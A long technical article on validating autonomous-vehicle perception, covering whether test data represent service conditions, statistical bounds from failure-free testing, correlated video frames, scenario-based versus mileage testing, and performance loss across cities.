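### How far do ordinary test drives stray?

Langner lists several causes of bias in test drives, including the distance to the company's sites, the locations of charging and filling stations, the availability of prototypes and the drivers' own preferences. Langner and colleagues had published these causes in a 2023 study of open-road tests. To see the effect, Langner compared three drives of 142 to 365 kilometres with a collection of 57,317 kilometres of test driving. None of the three matched the collection. One was driven almost entirely at 120 to 140 km/h, and about three quarters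 of it was on motorways, compared with about half of the collection.

An average over many drives may not be stable either. Langner scored how well a speed controller predicted the car's speed through bends on 107 drives totalling about 3,750 kilometres. The average over all drives was 1.8. Langner then added the drives one by one in 10,000 random orders and recalculated the average each time. After 3,000 kilometres, when the sample included more than 80% of the drives, the average could still differ from 1.8 by 0.3, or 17%, because a few drives contained rare situations that strongly affected the score. The controller is not a perception component, so the 17% figure does not apply to pedestrian detection, but rare situations may well have a similar effect there.

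Langner also tested whether standard statistics can identify a representative sample. Langner sorted bends into 16 categories by curvature and gradient, drew random sets of 5 to 50 drives, and compared each set with the whole collection. Larger sets should match the collection better, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell accordingly, from an average of 0.43 for sets of five drives to 0.02 for the single set of 50. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, rejected every set of 20 or more drives for which Langner reports a result and accepted seven of the 15 smaller ones.

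All the reported values are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test compared the 16 category values as two unordered lists of numbers. Such a comparison cannot detect which categories a sample contains too often, which may explain the result. Langner concludes more broadly that statistical measures cannot show whether samples this small are representative.

Even a suitable statistical test can pass a poor sample. If 30% of service is at night but only three of 20 test scenarios are, the scenarios include half the night driving they should. A random sample of 20 from service would contain three or fewer night scenarios about 11% of the time, so a statistical test at the usual 5% level would find no significant difference. With 30 night scenarios out of 200, it would easily detect the same mismatch. The Austrian Institute of Technology's *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*,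 a method for comparing real with synthetic scenarios, comes with a warning that the result depends on the test's statistical power. A developer who reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report how large a difference the test could have detected.

Langner's solution is to weight the results by each category's share of the reference, as in the day and night calculation, and to check only that every category appears. With 20 to 30 drives, nearly all 16 categories contained at least one bend, but only about half contained five. This is enough coverage to calculate a weighted result but not to make it accurate, since a category's whole weight may depend on one bend. If the developer knows each category's share in service, weighting makes the distance between tests and service matter less.

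### What if the road is known only from a sample?

Most of these comparisons treat the service shares as known. Robab Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues at the University of Warwick drop that assumption in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. Their method combines road observations with an initial estimate, which can come from experts, weather archives or traffic surveys. Let *y*ₖ be the initial estimate for category *k*, *c*ₖ the number of road observations in that category and *n* their total. The updated estimate is

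*θ*ₖ = (*n*₀*y*ₖ + *c*ₖ) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

The prior strength *n*₀ is the number of earlier observations that the initial estimate counts as. Suppose experts expect 30% of driving to be at night, and 40 of 100 road observations are at night. With a prior strength of 20, the updated share is (6 + 40)/120, or 38.3%. With a strength of 5, it is 39.5%. Since nobody can say exactly how much trust the experts deserve, the method uses a range of strengths, which gives an interval for the distance between tests and service.

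The paper's numerical example has five attributes with two levels each, giving 32 categories: weather, road type, time of day, traffic density and speed. In the assumed domain, 60% of driving is on motorways and 35% is at night, and bad weather is more common in towns than on motorways. The synthetic test suite contains 1,600 scenarios and deliberately overrepresents difficult conditions, for example by giving bad weather 1.4 times its normal weight and urban roads 1.3 times. For prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues report total variation distances of 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.0045, and conclude that the suite is highly representative of the inferred domain.

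The reported distances are surprisingly small for a suite built to differ from the domain. The paper's probability tables and multipliers imply a total variation distance of 0.106 between the suite and the assumed domain. For example, the share of slow urban driving in bad weather rises from 9.8% in the domain to 14.4% in the suite. Even a random sample of 1,600 scenarios from the assumed domain would on average lie about 0.05 from it, which is also more than the reported distances.

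The reported distances grow in proportion to *n*₀/(*n*₀ + 1600), which is 0.0031, 0.0062 and 0.0123 for the three strengths. This pattern suggests that the suite's own counts were used in place of the road observations. The updated estimate would then mix 1,600 parts of the suite with 5, 10 or 20 parts of the initial estimate, so it would have to lie very close to the suite. The paper uses the same symbols for the suite's counts and the road's, and it attributes the growing distance to the fading influence of the "observed scenario frequencies", which pulls the estimate away from the suite.

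The sizes of the distances fit less well. With a starting distance of 0.106, this calculation gives 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.0013, less than a third of the reported values, so the tables and the results are inconsistent in some further way. Even so, the example does not support the claim that the suite is representative. If separate road observations had confirmed the assumed shares exactly, the distance would have been 0.106 at every prior strength.

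Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the test suite and the estimate of the road often come from the same limited dataset, and that treating them as independent can conceal shared biases. They plan to address this in future work. Developers could easily make the same mistake. If a team records in one city and uses the recordings both to build its test suite and to estimate the city's traffic, it will find an excellent match whatever the traffic is really like.

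The intervals reflect uncertainty about the prior strength, but not the chance variation in a small set of road observations, because the example uses only the average estimate for each category. The lower end can also be too high. Suppose half the test suite is at night, the experts expect 60%, and 40 of 100 road observations are at night. At strengths of 50 and 200, the distance is 0.033, so the method would report that value for both ends of the interval. But at a strength of 100, the updated share is 50% and the distance is zero. A cautious safety case would use the upper end, which does not have this problem.

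### A million categories

Five attributes with two levels each leave out most of what affects a camera, but ten attributes with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, categories. If all of these were equally common in a service and a developer collected 100,000 scenarios from it, about 91% of the categories would be empty and the total variation distance would be 0.91, even though the sampling was perfectly random. Real conditions are less evenly spread, which lowers the figure, but the same effect occurs in any comparison with many sparse categories.

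Merging categories can reduce the distance without improving the data. In the first table, ignoring the road surface lowers it from 0.20 to zero. Merging can never increase the distance, because surpluses and shortages within the merged category cancel out. A developer could therefore meet a limit on the distance by describing the road more coarsely. The Warwick paper notes that current standards leave the boundaries between levels to more specific standards or to expert judgement. A safety case that reports a distance should therefore also list the categories used, preferably fixed before the comparison.

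Langner keeps the number of combinations manageable by comparing attributes in pairs. Ten attributes with eight levels each would give more than a billion full combinations, but only 2,880 pairs of levels. Comparing pairs catches the mismatch between light and road surface in the first table. It can still miss a shortage of test data that combines rain, darkness and no street lights, because each pair may have the right share even if the combination of all three does not.

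For quantities such as speed and distance, engineers can avoid categories. De Gelder and colleagues did this in 2022 for new scenarios generated from recorded traffic. Their method, as described in the Warwick paper, first uses singular value decomposition to reduce many related measurements to a few numbers that preserve most of the variation. Kernel density estimation then places a smooth hill of probability on each recorded example and adds the hills up, giving a continuous distribution from which to draw new scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues judge the result by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A braking manoeuvre generated at 51 km/h instead of 49 is then a near match, whereas with a category boundary at 50 the two would count as entirely different. The method still needs recordings that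 resemble the intended service, since it smooths and recombines what the recordings contain.

Wiesbrock starts from partial knowledge instead of a complete set of observations. Engineers first describe the domain as an ontology, a structured list of the things in it, their attributes and their relations. They then add how often each level of an attribute occurs, such as the share of rainy hours. Ten attributes with four levels each need only 30 such figures, because the fourth share of each attribute follows from the other three. These figures alone do not determine how often conditions occur together. If 30% of driving is at night and 30% is on wet roads, driving on wet roads at night could make up anything from 0 to 30% of the total.

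The engineers therefore also state how the attributes depend on one another, for example that summer is warmer than winter. Algorithms combine the frequencies and dependencies into a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of any combination of attributes from simpler probabilities. The algorithms use couplings, which are joint distributions that preserve the frequencies of the separate attributes, and optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging one distribution into another with the least total movement. When an engineer adds or merges levels, the software recalculates the network, so the engineer doesn't have to revise large tables of conditional probabilities by hand. Testers can use the model to draw representative cases, reweight old results or check whether training data are balanced.

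Wiesbrock applies the method to obstacle detection on automatic trains, modelling the weather, the track, its signals and the roads that cross it. This is an easier domain than city streets because a railway operator can survey a fixed line in advance. The model also depends on the engineers' assumptions. If they wrongly assume that rain and heavy traffic are unrelated, the algorithms will produce a complete and consistent distribution with the wrong share of rainy traffic jams. Wiesbrock lists comparison with empirical statistics as one use of such a model, and for road traffic that comparison seems indispensable.

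### Small distances and missing conditions

Even with the right categories and accurate shares, the distance can be small when the tests have a serious gap. Suppose fog makes up 0.2% of service and the tests contain none, but otherwise match service closely. The total variation distance is only 0.002. It would be the same if the tests covered every category but had 0.2 percentage points too much dry motorway driving and 0.2 too little dry town driving. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for the missing fog is about 0.0007, which also looks harmless. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated from service to tests, would be infinite, which is more useful for this purpose.

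A total of this kind weights conditions by how often they occur, regardless of how dangerous they are. The natural remedy is to publish the comparison for each category alongside the total, as the Warwick paper does in a chart, and to set a minimum number of tests for every category that occurs in service. This cannot help with a condition nobody listed, because neither the test data nor the road data has a category for it.

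### Comparing the images themselves

Test data can match the road in its shares of night, rain and pedestrians and still differ in the sensor data, as the example of the fleet's new camera showed. Engineers can add the camera model or the colour of the streetlights to the attributes they compare, but this does not account for causes of difference they have not thought of.

Comparing the network's internal responses to the images avoids the need to name each cause. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, or features, much like the leg-sensitive channels in the experiment by Burton and colleagues. Engineers can run test images and images from the deployment area through the same network and compare the two clouds of features. A widely used measure is the Fréchet distance, which Heusel and colleagues introduced for judging computer-generated images in 2017. It compares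 the averages of the features, how widely they spread and how they vary together. For a single feature with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it reduces to

(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)².

If the feature averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the test images, and 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15 in service, the result is (0.40 − 0.30)² + (0.10 − 0.15)² = 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. A new camera that dims every image could produce such a shift without changing any label.

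This is a good reply to the objection that labels miss what the network receives, but the features contain only what the network responds to. If a detector fails to react to pedestrians in dark clothing, a street with such a pedestrian may produce almost the same features as an empty one, and the comparison will miss the cases that matter most. Features from a second network, trained for another task, reduce this risk but may reflect differences that do not affect the detector. The Fréchet distance can also miss rare conditions, because a small group of foggy images hardly changes the averages, and it gives no indication of what the developer should record next.

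Another check is to train a classifier to tell test images from service images. If it succeeds on images not used in training, the two sets differ. The difference may be as trivial as the design of the number plates, so engineers still have to find out which features the classifier relies on. If the classifier fails, the sets may match, or it may have been too weak or had too few images, which is the same problem of statistical power that AIT describes.

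Labels and features work better together than separately. A developer can use labels to set the share of night driving, and then compare the features of the night images in the test set with those of night images from the intended city. A large difference would be a reason to divide the night category further or record new data. The comparison requires recordings from the city before the service begins, but often no expensive labelling of every pedestrian in them. It also requires a threshold for a large difference. Neither the Fréchet distance nor total variation provides one, because the same distance can leave one detector's miss rate unchanged and double another's.

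## How much does a mismatch weaken a claimed failure rate?

A developer can work out how much a mismatch weakens the claim that the tests were meant to support, instead of looking for a threshold for a distance. For the simplest kind of evidence, a series of tests without a failure, statisticians have a definite answer, which depends on how much more often each kind of condition occurs in service than in the tests. A mismatch that looks small when measured as a distance can weaken the claim by a factor of 50.

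### What can failure-free tests show?

Suppose a component fails in a proportion *q* of the cases it meets in service, and testers draw *N* cases independently from the same mix of cases. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With a failure rate of 1%, a run of 300 passes has a probability of about 5%, so a tester who sees such a run can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have probability *α*, where 1 − *α* is the confidence level. For small failure rates it is approximately

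*q* ≤ ln(1/*α*) / *N*.

The logarithm is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. A component that passes 3,000 tests therefore has a 95% bound of 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 cases. This means that a component with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the failure rate is below 0.001 with a probability of 95%.

Nuclear engineers have used this reasoning for a long time. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how testers ran the Sizewell B reactor's shutdown software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 0.001. It also lists the conditions that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, attaches to the formula. The tests must have the same distribution as the demands in operation and be independent of one another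 with respect to the cause of a failure. The testers must have an adequate way of detecting failures, and they must run more than 100 tests without any.

A reactor protection system easily satisfies most of these conditions. It restarts from the same state after each shutdown, and the correct response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down. A perception component has more difficulty satisfying them because each scene it processes follows from the one before, and the correct response is a list of objects that people first have to label.

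A perception network also fails in tests, so its developer usually needs a version of the formula that allows failures. Wiesbrock uses an interval that extends *z*√(*p*/*n*) on either side of the measured failure rate *p*, where *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the measured rate is half the permitted 0.001, keeping the interval below the limit takes about 7,700 tests, compared with 3,000 if none fail. Even then, a network whose true rate is half the limit would pass only about half the time. Wiesbrock therefore also limits the chance of rejecting a good network, which requires even more tests.

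### From tests to miles

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, applies the same formula to distance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through its example, an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason. The developer first sets an acceptable rate *A* for such events, for instance from the distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions. The required test distance without an event is then

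*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*.

If one event per million kilometres is acceptable, the developer must drive 3 million kilometres without an event. After an event, the developer cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. A test planned in advance to allow one event requires 4.7 million kilometres.

The best-known use of the formula is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle is no worse than this, its developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before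 release. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive that far, but only after release.

Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that similar calculations had been published almost 25 years before the RAND paper, both by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, and that the paper cites neither pair. In the same exchange, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, calls the RAND paper "dated" because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations.

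One of those limits is that the distance formula assumes a constant rate of events per kilometre, so it counts a kilometre on a quiet motorway the same as one through a busy city centre. A developer could collect 275 million miles on motorways and satisfy the formula even if its car could not handle pedestrians. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the test routes cover the relevant conditions.

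A common way to shorten the required test distance has the same problem. Not every needless braking causes a collision. If only one in ten does, the acceptable rate of needless braking is ten times higher, and 300,000 kilometres are enough. But that proportion depends on how closely other cars follow, which differs between a motorway at rush hour and a village street, so the assumed proportion also has to match the one in service.

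### When tests and service have different mixes

Bishop and Povyakalo asked what remains of the bound when the mix in the tests is wrong. They divide the cases into classes that do not overlap. Let *θ*ₖ be the share of class *k* in service, *n*ₖ the number of failure-free tests in that class, and *q*ₖ its unknown failure rate. The failure rate in service is the sum of all *θ*ₖ*q*ₖ. The test results leave open any set of failure rates that would have produced a clean run with a probability of at least *α*. To a close and slightly pessimistic approximation, these are the rates for which

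Σ *n*ₖ*q*ₖ ≤ ln(1/*α*).

This works like a budget, which is 3.0 at 95% confidence. Each increase in a class's failure rate uses up the budget in proportion to the number of tests in that class, and raises the failure rate in service in proportion to the class's share of service. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the most service per test. If *π*ₖ is the class's share of the tests, the result is

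failure rate in service ≤ max(*θ*ₖ/*π*ₖ) × ln(1/*α*) / *N*.

The last part is the ordinary bound, and the factor in front of it is the largest ratio of service share to test share among the classes. If the test and service mixes are identical, the factor is 1. In the day and night example, where night encounters make up 5% of the tests and 30% of service, the factor is 6.

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the formula with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. In the variant below, class 3 is far more common in service than the developer expected.

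| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of service | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

If service had matched the tests, the 95% bound on the failure rate would have been 0.001. The ratio of 51 raises it to 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040. A component that fails in 39% of class 3 cases still has a 5% chance of passing all six class 3 tests. Because class 3 makes up 10.2% of service cases, those failures alone would give an overall failure rate of 4.0%. The other 2,994 clean tests do not help rule this out. The 3,000 tests provide only about as much evidence as 59 tests with the service mix, which would also include six class 3 cases.

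The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.10. If the failure rate within each class stays the same, the overall rate in service can be at most 10 percentage points above the rate in the test mix. That bound is too loose to help a developer with a target of 0.1%. The largest ratio is therefore more useful for a claim based on failure-free tests, and a safety case that reports the distance should also report the ratio. Merging classes can lower either figure without improving the data.

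### Classes with few tests or none

Protecting the bound against growth in a rare class takes few extra tests. With 300 extra tests of class 3, the bound returns to 0.001, because the class then has 306 tests, which is 10.2% of 3,000. This works only if the developer has guessed which class will grow. If class 1 grows by 10 points instead, the bound is 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.0022, but their formula gives 0.0023.) Adding 300 tests to every class keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class grows by up to 10 points, but it increases the total number of tests by half.

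A developer who knows even less can set an upper limit on the share of every class. If no class exceeds 20% of service and the target failure rate is 0.001, each class needs about 600 failure-free tests, whatever its real share. The total is 3,000 tests for five classes and about 19,000 for the 32 categories in the Warwick example, so a more detailed description of the road requires more tests.

If a class has no tests, the budget places no limit on its failure rate. The bound must then allow for the component failing every time in that class, so it includes the class's entire share of service. If fog makes up 0.2% of service and the tests contain none, 3,000 failure-free tests that otherwise match service give a bound of about 0.003. A million more tests in clear weather could not bring the bound below 0.002. Five failure-free tests in fog would lower that minimum to about 0.001. This is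 a strong argument for testing every known class, but it relies on the five tests being a fair sample of fog. If they all took place on one lightly misty morning, they would support a much weaker claim than the calculation implies.

The service shares are also estimates, so the bound has to include their uncertainty. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method from ISO 21448 that separates the frequency of a dangerous condition from the probability of failing in it. The developer can estimate the frequency from traffic data and the probability from tests, then multiply their upper bounds. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the product holds with at least 95% confidence.

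### What prior knowledge can add

The worst case in these calculations may seem absurd, because few engineers would believe that a detector that works perfectly in thousands of clear scenes fails in two fifths of the scenes of another class. An assessor can take this judgement into account with Bayesian statistics, by starting with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called the prior, and updating it with the test results. But the prior must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and after a test with no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on details of the prior for which the assessor had no evidence.

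Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the parts of the prior they can defend, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this value". Many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support after the tests.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to RAND's problem. Their assessor is 90% sure, before any road tests, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability falls on a car slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that car makes the claim false but is still quite likely to drive a long way without a fatality. Such a car would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without one. If the test car does so, the odds in favour of the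 safer car rise from 9:1 to 19:1, which is a probability of 95%. The assessor therefore needs a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the same method requires 476 million miles.

The reduction comes from the prior, which already supplied 90% confidence towards the required 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is reasonable for a claim about a whole car. A similar basis is much harder to find for a pedestrian detector, because prior confidence in a detector usually comes from its earlier test results, which may share the mismatch that worries the assessor.

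### Can evidence move to a new domain?

A company whose vehicles have driven safely in one city or season will want to use that record as evidence for the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and is about to drive there in spring and summer. The software stays the same and only the mix of conditions changes. The assessor wants to show that the vehicle fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Beforehand, the assessor is 80% sure for each season that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure that the rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

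Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst-case confidence of 84.4% from 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The published confidence levels are too high to be worst-case values. Suppose an assessor gives a 70% probability to the vehicle failing once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons, and 10% to it failing slightly more than once in 1,000 in both. The assessor gives another 10% to it never failing in winter but failing slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer, and the last 10% to it always failing in winter but only once in 10,000 scenarios in summer. These beliefs satisfy all the paper's conditions, yet they give 82.7% confidence after the summer scenarios alone and 84.7% with the winter ones added. By this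 calculation, the winter record is worth about 160 summer scenarios, which still supports the broader finding that old evidence counts, but for much less than its size suggests.

The result depends almost entirely on the 90% belief. If the assessor were certain that summer is no worse, every winter scenario would count in full. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show how much a little doubt matters in their version of the problem, where a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and moves to another. Their assessor has no direct prior confidence about the new city, only the comparison with the old one. An assessor who is certain that the new city is no worse needs no further miles, while one who is 99% sure needs 19 million and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the first city required. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the old city increase the number needed in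 the new one, because they make it more likely that the old city was unusually easy.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support the 90% by noting that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter operation and 9% of summer operation. They don't derive the 90% from these shares, and the shares alone aren't enough to derive it, because the failure rate within each type of scenario can also differ between seasons. Suppose the vehicle fails in 0.04% of adverse scenarios and 0.01% of ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is then 0.0142% in winter and 0.0127% in summer. But if more cyclists raise the failure rate in ordinary summer scenarios to 0.013%, the overall summer rate becomes 0.0154%, making summer more dangerous than winter despite its smaller share of adverse scenarios.

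Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would give the winter record far more weight. The share of ordinary scenarios rises from 86% to 91%, so the largest ratio is 1.06, and 1,000 winter scenarios would count as about 945 summer ones. The formula assumes that each class keeps its failure rate from one season to the next, whereas the Bayesian method allows a 10% chance that summer is worse for any reason. The choice between roughly 945 and 120 therefore depends on whether the classes capture what makes scenes difficult for the detector. The Bayesian paper proposes that the 90% probability that summer is no worse should in future be based on a measure of representativeness. A distance would not be enough, because it is the same whether the new domain is easier or harder.

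### Logs that omit the kind of failure

Records from earlier operation may also lack details the assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not which error it made.

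Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with such a log can be overconfident even after taking the worst case over all defensible priors. The missing detail makes no difference while the monitor has no failures. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion clean decisions and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence in the original claim, an assessor who knows the kind of failure needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions, while an assessor with the coarse log needs about a thousandth of that. If the assessor who knows the kind also cannot rule out that one kind of failure never happens, no number of clean decisions is enough for that assessor to regain 95% confidence.

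The reason is that a very low total failure rate can consist of different mixes of false positives and false negatives. Suppose the assessor has good evidence that the monitor rarely fails but none about how its failures divide between the two kinds. One belief consistent with this evidence is that a good monitor makes only false positives. Under that belief, a single false negative would prove that the monitor is not a good one. The assessor can't draw this conclusion from a coarse log, which doesn't show whether a failure was a false negative or a false positive. The worst case over the priors applies only to the data and the model that the assessor has used. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible division of the failures and use the lowest result. For two failures, the possible divisions are two false positives, two false negatives or one of each.

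The most extreme version depends on a belief that few engineers would hold, since every known pedestrian detector both misses people and reports people who are not there. Even a very small minimum rate for each kind of error makes recovery possible in principle. But the same reasoning applies to other gaps in the record. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Popov, who compared an analysis that distinguished a vehicle's operating modes with a supposedly conservative one that ignored them, and found that the second was sometimes more optimistic. For perception, a log should at least separate missed objects from false detections and record the light, weather and road type. Without those conditions, a developer cannot calculate the ratio between each condition's share of service and its share of testing.

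### How many tests are in a video?

All of these bounds depend on the number of independent tests, and counting every recorded frame as a test overstates that number. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 50 frames of a pedestrian in five seconds, but these are not 50 independent tests, because neighbouring frames usually contain the same objects in almost the same places. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) uses this similarity to estimate a detector's errors. Misses also tend to persist from frame to frame, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge for unusual cars.

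Suppose 3,000 frames without a miss come from 60 encounters with pedestrians, and the detector either sees a pedestrian throughout an encounter or not at all. Then the developer has only 60 independent tests, and the 95% bound on the miss rate is about 0.05 instead of 0.001. Counting frames instead of encounters makes the bound 50 times too low, an error as large as the one the mismatch causes in Bishop and Povyakalo's example.

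Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model the cases in between with a failure rate *x* and a probability *λ* that one failure follows another. When failures are rare, a new run of them starts with a probability of about (1 − *λ*)*x* per test, so *n* clean tests count as roughly (1 − *λ*)*n* independent ones. With *λ* = 0.98, failures come in runs of 50 on average, and 3,000 frames again count as 60. With *λ* = 1, the component either fails every test or passes every test, so one with a failure rate of 0.0001 has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the testing lasts.

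An assessor seldom knows *λ*. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor assigns a 5% probability that successes and failures come in clusters. As tests without a failure accumulate, the worst-case confidence in the component rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because clustering becomes a more likely explanation for an extremely long run of successes than a good component. For instance, the tests may have been unrepresentatively easy, or the testers may have overlooked failures.

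*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to autonomous vehicles. Isolated failures among many successes can help because they are evidence against perfect clustering. With them, confidence in the claimed failure rate can eventually approach certainty, where a record with no failures would have undermined it. Each additional failure still increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it further.

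Clustering also means that two detectors with the same miss rate per frame can carry very different risks, as in the stopped-car example. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied the perception errors of a simulated car following another vehicle. The car collided less often when it detected the vehicle in more frames, but the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

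A developer can reduce both problems by treating each encounter with a pedestrian as one test, and counting a failure when the detector misses the pedestrian for long enough to be dangerous. This leaves far fewer tests, and even these may not be independent, since encounters from the same drive share the same weather, camera and streets. A cautious developer would also check how much the result changes when each drive counts as one test.

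### Miles or scenarios?

Because random driving produces so few dangerous encounters, most developers also stage or simulate them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, compares the two approaches. Mile-based testing uses whatever scenarios arise during driving, so it samples the operational profile if the test cars drive where and when the service will. Scenario-based testing divides the ODD into types of scenario and tests each type deliberately, usually ignoring how common it is.

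Their model assumes a single fault and gives the expected failure rate after testers have looked for it and repaired it if they found it. If *q* is the probability that a random scenario from service triggers the fault, the expected failure rate after *t* random tests is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, each scenario type has its own probability of revealing the fault. When only one type can reveal the fault and testers divide their tests equally among *n* types, scenario-based testing does better than random testing if that type makes up less than 1/*n* of service, and worse if it makes up more.

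Suppose there are 100 types and 1,000 tests, and the fault appears in 5% of the scenarios of one type.

| | Type is 0.1% of service | Type is 10% of service |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before testing | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Chance that random tests find the fault | 5% | 99% |
| Chance that ten tests of each type find it | 40% | 40% |
| Expected failure rate after random tests | 0.0048% | 0.0033% |
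| Expected failure rate after tests of each type | 0.0030% | 0.30% |

Scenario-based testing is eight times as likely to find the rare fault, but this lowers the failure rate by less than 0.002 percentage points. It leaves the common fault in place 60% of the time, which causes far more failures in service. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of operation, so repairing many of them would hardly change the system's reliability.

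The comparison has two limits. It measures failures rather than harm, so a rare fault that kills someone counts no more than a common one that dents a bumper. It also assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no others, which retraining a neural network does not guarantee. Both limits apply equally to the two approaches, and neither is a reason to think that covering every type of scenario shows how safe the car is. Zhao and colleagues point out that the failure rate remains unknown even after testers fully meet a coverage criterion.

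Scenario tests can still support a claim about the failure rate if the developer weights the results by each scenario type's share of driving in service, as in the day and night calculation. If the testers chose difficult examples within a type, the developer must correct for that too. Staged or simulated scenes also require evidence that their outcomes match those on the road.

Choosing routes with many hazards is a compromise between the two approaches. Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways of shortening road tests, and they give this one their lowest rating for both threats to validity and readiness. They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace driving on real roads. The added value of each kilometre on a hazardous route depends on which hazards are more common there and how often the system fails in each, so twice as many hazards do not necessarily double that kilometre's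 value.

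## How much does perception performance change when conditions change?

Reweighting test results, or correcting a confidence bound for a new mix of conditions, works only if the component's failure rate in each condition stays the same when the mix changes. Researchers can check this by training a detector on recordings from one city or set of sensors and testing it on recordings from another. The detector's score usually falls, often by a third or more. Some of the causes, such as the length of local cars, are conditions that few engineers would have thought to list.

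Most of these studies report average precision (AP). A detector gives each object it reports a confidence value, and engineers set the threshold that value must reach for the report to count. A lower threshold lets the detector find more real objects but also produces more false reports. AP summarises this trade-off over all thresholds in one number, which is 100% for a detector that finds every object and makes no false reports. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians. Both depend on the rule for matching reports to labels. For cars, many studies require the reported and labelled boxes to overlap by at least 70%.

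### A new city or country

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two cities where the same type of car carried the same sensors. StreamPETR, a detector that uses several cameras, was trained on the Singapore part of the nuScenes dataset and tested in Boston, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. It scored 10.2% mAP, while the same detector trained on all of nuScenes, including Boston, scored 16.5%. A second network, which classifies areas of the surroundings in a top-down view, scored 43.5% instead of 76.0% on a measure of overlap.

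The model whose training included Boston also had more than twice as much data, but that probably explains little of the 6.3-point gap in detection. When Qian and colleagues cut the real Singapore data to a fifth in a variant that added computer-generated images, detection fell by only 1.9 points. A more serious problem is that the nuScenes cars often drove the same streets more than once, so the model may have been tested on streets it was trained on.

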